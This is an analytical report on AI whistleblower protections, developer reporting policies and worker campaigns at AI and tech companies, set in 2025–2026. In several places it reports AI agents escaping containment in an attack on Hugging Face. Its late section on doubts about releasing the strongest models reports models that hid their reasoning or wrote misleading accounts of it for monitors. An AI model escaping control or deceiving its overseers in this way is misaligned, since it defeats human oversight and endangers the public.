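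US law mostly protects people who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the attack on Hugging Face as an example. If an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that the test environment was too weak and had warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person's job. The federal statute that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees, and most states protect only reports of broken laws.

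### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that they could not acknowledge the agreement existed, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Employees had to decide quickly, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

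Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. Vox published Piper's first article on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Four days later Vox published leaked documents. Business Insider reported that they showed Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity in April 2023, and that those papers included the powers in question. His signature made the apology harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

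OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their equity or enforce their promises not to criticise the company. It also removed that promise from its standard exit papers. These changes are grade 2, with strong attribution to Kokotajlo's refusal and the leaks. Altman said staff had already been rewriting the exit papers for about a month, so future leavers might have got better terms anyway. But OpenAI did not release people who had already signed until after Vox published the documents.

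On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to use contracts or threats to equity to stop criticism about risks;
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
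- not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made staff give up federal rewards for reporting violations and get the company's consent before talking to regulators. The SEC can punish a company for such terms even if nobody has enforced them, but no penalty against OpenAI has become public.

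The letter's influence is harder to trace than the leaks'. OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous hotline to April 2024, two months before the letter. In October 2024 it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, which is grade 1. The letter and the scandal over exit agreements probably both contributed. OpenAI has not accepted the fourth commitment, and its current policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct.

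Some former employees used their new freedom to sign the Not For Private Gain letter against OpenAI's restructuring plan. Under the old terms, they could have lost their shares for signing.

### Lawyers, money and a second opinion

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project in Berlin founded in 2024, supports insiders at frontier developers. Its Contact Hub refers them to support organisations and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants offer financial help. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer might ask whether a type of network connection is safe during a hacking test, without naming the company or the model. An expert's answer could show that the worry is mistaken before the engineer risks their career over it.

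Psst.org, a nonprofit for technology workers in general, tries to keep people from having to complain alone. They can leave information in an encrypted digital safe, and the group's lawyers look for others who have reported something similar.

A worker needs legal advice before making the first report, because who receives it can determine whether the law applies. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that the main anti-retaliation rule for people who report securities violations doesn't protect someone who has told only the company. Most people still tell the company first, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites SEC figures showing that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers and 95 percent of those who suffered retaliation had first reported internally.

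If those figures described the same group of people, the relative risk for those who reported internally first would be

(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) = about 6.3 times

that of people who went straight to the SEC. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers successful cases and the other covers retaliation cases. But a company can't easily punish an employee it doesn't know has complained.

Free legal help covers only part of what an AI researcher could lose by speaking up. For example, a researcher who has $4 million in unvested shares and sees a one in four chance of being fired for it would face an expected loss of $1 million. A researcher from abroad may also lose the right to stay in the country. AIWI's guide for lawmakers, listed in its *Publications*, recommends protections against both kinds of pressure.

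The number of AI workers these groups have helped isn't public. AIWI says the organisations and lawyers in its hub have helped thousands of whistleblowers, but that figure seems to cover their work in every industry. AIWI's database of whistleblowing at AI and large technology companies had 22 cases by March 2026, 16 of them anonymous. It doesn't measure how many people used AIWI's services.

### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

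An employee who can't find the company's whistleblowing policy may not know whom to tell, and outsiders can't judge whether a secret policy is any good. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign asking six developers to publish their policies and, as a second step, regular figures on how many reports they received and what happened to those reports. More than 35 people and organisations signed in support. According to The Information, one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

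Only OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy when the campaign began. In December 2025 Anthropic published part of its own, covering breaches of its safety framework. Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic also promised to monitor whether the policy works, but did not commit to publishing the results.

A month later OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. The new policy added a separate process for AI safety concerns, which can reach the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

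| Developer | Policy public by January 2026? | Quality score, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | In part | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 4.9 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |

The scores are out of ten and come from the *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They predate the two new policies. Google had the highest average without publishing its policy, so openness doesn't necessarily indicate quality. Mistral, the sixth developer in the campaign, had not published a full policy by December 2025 either.

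Anthropic's publication is grade 1 and OpenAI's revision is grade 2. The evidence that the campaign caused these changes is moderate for Anthropic and weak for OpenAI. AIWI says Anthropic acted without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, but the internal reporting rules in California's SB 53 were about to take effect. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when the group sent its recommendations, and the new text refers to the California law.

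The revised policy still leaves the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to provide an update within 30. For a safety concern, the compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the policy states is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks senior managers have knowingly accepted too much risk may therefore learn only that the right managers made the decision. AIWI also found no appeal process and no clear sign that an employee could enforce the company's promises in court.

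### What the law protects

SB 53 gives some employees whistleblower protections they can enforce themselves. These "covered employees" are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents (National Law Review). If they have reasonable cause to believe there is a violation of SB 53 or a danger from catastrophic risk, they can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A company's contracts and policies can't forbid these reports (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

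Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom the employee has accused. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

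Other staff get less protection. California already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, which now includes a large developer breaking its own safety framework. But SB 53 does not cover a salesperson who learns of a dangerous experiment that is lawful. Contractors lost their protection when legislators narrowed the bill, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The law also excludes outside companies that test models, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, even though their staff may be the first to find a problem.

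SB 53's harm threshold is also high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a safety researcher believed that a model could help someone poison a building's water and kill 20 people, the warning would need another legal basis, such as a breach of the company's framework. LawAI also doubts that a report would necessarily lead to action, because the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a developer change its behaviour.

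The new rights are grade 3, and civil society deserves a good share of the credit. Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and whistleblower protection was in the bill before legislators added most of its other safety duties. The scandal at OpenAI had given the sponsors a concrete example. Elected officials still made the final decisions, including dropping contractors from the protection.

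A proposed federal law would cover more warnings than California's. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold for deaths or damage. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not enacted either version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, so the federal campaign is grade 0 for now.

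The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants, former employees and people who help a whistleblower, among others. The report still has to concern a suspected breach. But because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a dangerous shortcut is more likely to count as a breach.

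EU law can even protect someone who goes to the press in some circumstances. The country appendix to OpenAI's policy lists them, including an imminent danger to the public and a regulator's failure to act in time. A researcher employed in San Francisco can use the European Commission's reporting channel, but probably can't rely on EU law to prevent their dismissal.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

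Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and foreign intelligence services would like a developer's training methods. OpenAI says that, partly because of its technology's implications for US national security, its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

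An employee may also have incomplete information. Someone who sees a failed test may not hear that another team fixed the fault the next day. If researchers expect their messages to leak, they may stop writing down their doubts, which would make it harder for managers to notice problems.

Those are good arguments for sending sensitive information to a regulator before a newspaper, but weaker ones against protecting people who go to the regulator. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. California's SB 53 reduces that danger by exempting whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law. A 2016 federal law also shields people who confidentially give trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but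 it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

Secrecy about the reporting policy itself is much harder to justify, because a competitor would gain nothing from learning whom Google's employees can call or how quickly they can expect an answer.

### What insiders have revealed

The clearest recent case of a leak changing a product came from Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published internal rules that had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted those passages after Reuters asked about them. The deletion is grade 2, with strong attribution to the leak. However, the case concerned child safety, and there is no public documentation of a support group being involved.

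Other disclosures have helped people use different levers, such as lawsuits. In July 2024, OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. The Raines, who sued OpenAI a year later, made the same allegation in court. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, filed after the Hugging Face attack, quotes current and former employees who feared "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The employees' statements gave outsiders something specific to ask about, but neither case has yet produced a court order on testing.

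Public resignations have produced more attention than visible change. In February 2026, safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). An Anthropic researcher who quit in September said people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Such statements are evidence of what insiders believe, but test results and dates are more useful to officials.

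David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised the company's culture in an essay that autumn and called for precautions like those in the nuclear industry. iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also mentions that OpenAI had delayed a model over safety concerns. There is no good public evidence that Robinson's criticism caused the delay.

On the public record, no whistleblower's disclosure in 2025 or 2026 has clearly changed how a frontier developer tests, contains or releases its most capable models. Hugging Face, not an OpenAI employee, alerted OpenAI to the July attack, and OpenAI itself told the attorney general how often it had lost control of its agents. Some OpenAI staff noticed suspicious activity in June. If one of them had reported it to the state then, an outsider might have become involved before the attack, though it is doubtful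 that SB 53 would have protected whoever reported it.

Confidential reports may have prompted changes that the public doesn't know about. California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These summaries should at least show whether people are using the law.

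### Disputed firings

OpenAI has dismissed several people who raised concerns, citing other reasons in each case. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that the company had also objected to his warning the board about weak security.

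In early 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). The timing alone can't show which account is true.

The most important dispute for frontier safety began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times, 2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and reports that some sensitive information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.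 The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In an open letter, they warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

If OpenAI fired the researchers only for giving information to a nonprofit, SB 53 probably wouldn't help them, because it doesn't cover disclosures to nonprofits. An employee who wants expert advice from such a group therefore has to leave out anything confidential, as AIWI's Third Opinion requires. But if the researchers had also warned managers about a catastrophic risk, and could show that those warnings contributed to their firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

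## When have workers changed what an AI company does?

Workers' power over an AI company depends largely on how hard they are to replace. OpenAI can fire three researchers without losing much if their colleagues stay. It would lose far more if hundreds left in protest, because few people know how to train a frontier model and competitors would hire them at once. For example, if 30 researchers threatened to quit and each departure would cost the company $50 million, it would stand to lose $1.5 billion. If 300 data labelers made the same threat and each replacement cost $500 to train, it would stand to lose $150,000.

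Ordinary technology staff fall in between. A large company can replace most of its engineers and salespeople within months, but they see internal documents, and their protests attract reporters and put off recruits. Data workers usually work for an outsourcing firm, so the AI company can respond to trouble by moving the contract to another firm or country. Screenwriters, actors and others whose work AI may replace mostly don't work for AI developers. They can strike only against their own employers, who might replace them with the technology.

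### Google's drone contract

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to develop software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. News reports revealed Google's role in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

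Google's decision to leave Project Maven is grade 2, with strong attribution to the staff. No law or court required it, and it came three months after the protests began. Losing a few dozen machine-learning engineers could easily have cost Google more than the $9 million it had told staff the contract was worth, although leaked emails showed that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Press coverage added to the pressure, but much of it relied on employees' leaks.

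Google's employees changed what the company did, but they did not stop the military from getting the software. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

The pledge was weaker than the decision because it was only a promise (grade 1), and Google dropped it in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. By then Google had laid off 12,000 people and was competing with OpenAI for the lead in AI, so staff had less reason to think that managers feared losing them. Staff also had no contract or statute to enforce, so Google could drop the pledge by editing a web page.

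Employees had already found it harder to repeat the 2018 win. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by Google and Amazon workers and outside activists, calls on both companies to abandon Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract, so the campaign's main demand is graded 0. Nimbus was worth over 100 times the figure Google had given for Maven, and far fewer employees took part in the sit-ins than had signed the 2018 letter.

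### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A similar campaign at Microsoft, called No Azure for Apartheid after the company's cloud service, had a more complicated result. Employees had been raising concerns about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology since 2024. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling. Late that month, protesters held a sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests. On 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had switched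 off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

The shutdown is grade 2. Staff, reporters and investors had been pressing the company, but the reporting was probably decisive. Employees had campaigned for more than a year while the services stayed on, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. In his message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. He didn't credit the protesters. The shareholder vote on Microsoft's human-rights checks came more than two months after the shutdown, so it can't have caused the decision.

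Still, the influence of the press is hard to separate from that of staff. Smith wrote that The Guardian had relied "in part" on sources outside Microsoft, and the newspaper had also used leaked company documents. Employees may therefore have had more influence as sources than as protesters. The protests probably made the story harder to ignore, and Smith acknowledged that many staff cared about the issue. There is strong evidence that the reporting changed what Microsoft did, and moderate evidence that the staff campaign did.

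Google's experience supports that reading. Its employees protested too, but no newspaper confronted the company with comparable evidence of a customer breaking its terms of service. However, the two campaigns also asked for different things. No Tech for Apartheid wants Google to give up a whole contract, while Microsoft had to cut off only some services to one unit of the Israeli military.

That business included at least 635 active Israeli military subscriptions, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the shutdown would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to other subscriptions. The military may not have needed those subscriptions, since Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External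 Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, mentions public reports that the military planned to take the data to a competing cloud.

To respect the customer's privacy, the reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as invoices and emails, and never looked at what the Israeli military had stored. Microsoft promised to check national-security contracts more strictly before signing them and to look more closely at employees who hold foreign security clearances. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) connects these measures to the inquiry into the surveillance. The general manager of Microsoft Israel left in May, which Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes directly to the review. The Decoder (2026) pointed out that Microsoft did not mention the departure in its summary.

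For employees, the most useful change is Trusted Technology Review, a new channel for reporting concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how Microsoft develops or deploys its technology. The change is grade 2, with moderate attribution to the staff campaign, because Microsoft listed employees' concerns among the reasons for its inquiry. But Investor Advocates for Social Justice cite a Bloomberg report that Microsoft asked the FBI for help tracking protests, flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" and deleted some staff posts. Employees who have read that may not trust the channel and may prefer to call a reporter.

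### Content moderators and data labellers in Kenya

The people who prepare data for AI systems are in a weaker position than Microsoft's engineers. In 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to have workers in Nairobi label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for such material. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama also supplied moderators who removed violent posts from Facebook.

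Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator from South Africa, after he tried to organise his colleagues in 2019. He sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in 2022. Early the next year Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation, and more than 180 moderators brought another case. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel, the firm taking over the work, had refused to hire them because of their activism.

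Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over it because it did not operate in the country. The moderators won on this point in the employment court in 2023 and again on appeal in September 2024. In June 2023 a judge also ordered the companies to keep the moderators in work and provide proper medical and psychological care until the case ended. The order was grade 3 and clearly resulted from the suit. It helped the workers less than its terms suggested, since they later went back to court to complain that they had not been paid.

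The appeal ruling could have a longer-lasting effect. If a technology company has to answer in court for how its contractor treats people, it can't avoid the cost by outsourcing the work. But litigation is slow, and the moderators had lost their jobs before any court could decide whether the dismissals were legal. By December 2024, a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder.

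In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. That July, former ChatGPT labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the industry. Labellers founded a separate group, the Data Labelers Association, in 2025. None of these groups has a publicly known collective agreement with OpenAI or Meta.

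Meta can easily move the work to another country. By 2025 a contractor was moderating its content from Ghana, where workers described similar conditions and lawyers were preparing new cases. A union in one country is unlikely to raise wages if the company can respond by leaving. It would do better with allies in the places where the contract might go next, and building those ties is one purpose of an international alliance of moderators' unions that launched in Nairobi in April 2025.

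### The Hollywood writers' strike

Unlike the Kenyan workers, American screenwriters had a union that represented almost everyone who did the job, and their industry couldn't easily replace them. When the Writers Guild of America asked for limits on AI in 2023, the studios rejected its proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. About 11,500 writers went on strike on 2 May and stayed out for 148 days.

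The contract that ended the strike set several rules on AI:

- A studio can't treat AI as a writer or AI output as source material.
- It can't make a writer use AI software, though a writer may choose to with the studio's consent.
- It must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

The first rule protects writers' pay and credit. Without it, a studio that asked a writer to fix a chatbot's script could call the job a rewrite, pay less than it would for an original screenplay, and deny the writer full credit.

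The terms are grade 3 because the union can take a studio to arbitration for breaking them. The strike clearly won them, since the studios had refused to negotiate such limits before it began. But AI was one of several issues, along with streaming pay and the number of writers on a show, and writers might not have stayed on strike for five months over AI alone.

Other performers' contracts placed stronger limits on copying people's likenesses. Actors struck for 118 days in the same year and won rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas. Video game performers went on strike in July 2024 and ratified a contract a year later. It lets them suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike, which stops employers from replacing striking performers with their digital copies.

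The writers' agreement with the studios did not regulate the companies that build AI models. The two sides could not agree on whether studios may train AI on scripts, so the guild only reserved its right to object. Amazon and Apple, which make films and also develop AI, accepted the terms in their role as studios. A profession that wants to influence how developers build models needs another lever, such as a copyright suit like the one authors brought against Anthropic.

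The writers' contract also ran for three years, after which the union had to bargain again. But until then the studios could not withdraw their promises the way Google withdrew its pledge on weapons.

### Inside the frontier laboratories

The most powerful staff action at a frontier developer restored Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The board removed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

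The change is grade 2, and the staff deserve much of the credit. Over 90 percent of them threatened to quit, which would have left the board with little to govern. Microsoft made the threat credible by promising a job to everyone who wanted one. Other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

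This case suggests that powerful workers will not always make AI safer. OpenAI's staff helped remove most of the directors who had tried to use their authority over the chief executive, even though the directors' legal duty was to the company's mission, not its investors. Researchers with valuable shares can have the same reason as investors to want the company to grow fast.

#### Letters and a union over military work

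Military contracts became an issue for staff again in 2026, when hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

The letter did not stop OpenAI from taking the Pentagon's business. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) made a point already evident from Maven eight years earlier, that if one company refuses, another is likely to step in. Employees' criticism was at most one of several pressures that led OpenAI to rewrite its surveillance clause. In April hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but the company made a classified deal with the Pentagon.

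Some of Google DeepMind's London staff then tried to form a union. Fortune (2026) reported that in early May the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 people. The workers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Press reports mentioned a vote of 98 percent in favour, but Computer Weekly reported that only Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted, so the result doesn't show how many of the 1,000 support a union.

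Google refused the request and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The offer of talks is grade 1, with strong attribution to the unions. The unions could also ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to order recognition if enough of the staff want it. An order would give them a legal right to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss military contracts, but the law would not require it to.

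### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of competing developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI could soon automate the work of improving AI, and that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

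The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them don't want a pause but do want the option of one, with a neutral party to check that every company complies.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. A count by Andrew Trask from the first evening, reproduced by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, breaks down most of the early names:

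| Company | Signatories | Workforce on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that figure must cover only part of the company, while the signatories may come from all of it. A substantial number of Meta employees signed too, but thezvi noticed that SpaceX's AI division was missing. About 4 percent of the workforce in the table had signed, compared with the over 90 percent of OpenAI's employees who signed the 2023 letter.

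Senior people were much more likely to sign, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

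A petition that managers sign and help to write is closer to an industry asking for regulation that would also apply to its competitors than to staff putting pressure on managers. Amodei and Altman agreed without anyone having to threaten them. Many ordinary researchers did take a professional risk by signing, and some wrote comments much stronger than the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

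The mild wording helped attract so many names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI, called it "softpedaling" and objected to phrases that made superintelligence sound like a problem ordinary security measures could solve. In thezvi's view, stronger language would have attracted fewer signatures, and broad support mattered more. That is probably right for a letter meant to tell Washington that people across the industry are worried. Choosing breadth over stronger language would be a mistake in a letter meant to change an employer's behaviour, because the signatories asked nothing of their employers and threatened no consequences.

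#### What executives and governments did next

Developers became more cautious in the following weeks. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and introduced new safety practices. In September, Amodei called for slower progress and promised to give outside evaluators lasting access inside Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

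The evidence that the letter caused any of this is weak. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI acted after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in thinking at the developers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter and borrowed its central phrase, but said he had changed his mind because of the attack and the growing speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic had already called for a global pause mechanism in early June, almost two months before the letter.

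Each company could learn from the letter that people at the others shared its fears. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another developer, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An executive who knows that competitors' chief scientists want a slowdown risks less by proposing one. But Amodei and Altman had their own ways of learning this, and Altman had been talking about pacing before the letter appeared.

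The signatories got little from the government they had addressed. In September, President Trump said guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but Congress as a whole was far from a consensus (Roll Call (2026), *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). The White House accord later that month called for outside checks but not for pacing tools. The companies' endorsements are grade 1, and the request itself is grade 0 on the public record.

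One resignation may have impressed lawmakers more than the 1,300 signatures, because someone who gives up a job at a leading developer is easier to believe than someone who signs a statement alongside their boss. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Three senators from both parties were soon negotiating a safety bill, which people familiar with the talks said was largely motivated by his resignation, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). The senators were also worried about the summer's hacking incidents.

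### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

By November the disagreement inside the companies had sharpened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

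Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is a grade 2 change in frontier safety practices. The evidence that staff influenced these decisions is weak, because neither company said that staff pressure had influenced them, and the same test results could have alarmed both managers and researchers.

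These researchers could go further than a letter or an anonymous interview by refusing to start a training project until outsiders had checked the containment. If enough of the people who run the project refused, the company would have trouble replacing them quickly. The demand would also be specific enough for managers to meet. But each researcher would risk a job and perhaps millions of dollars in shares, and would have to trust colleagues to do the same. A refusal at one developer could also help a competitor, unless staff at several companies acted together.

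Researchers may lose this bargaining power as AI does more of their work. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. Writing code is only part of research, but if AI could do four-fifths of what those 30 researchers do, the loss from their leaving might fall from $1.5 billion to $300 million, and a company that fully automated its research could let them go.

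## What have ballot measures stopped or started?

Developers need land and electricity for their data centres, and residents who don't want a data centre nearby can sometimes force a vote. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures and 46 wins for restriction. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio, so they must differ in other states. Lundry's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026), adds county records and local reporting to the list kept by the election website Ballotpedia, which may explain the extra six measures. About 260,000 people voted on these measures, and 73 percent chose restriction.

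### How a question reaches the ballot

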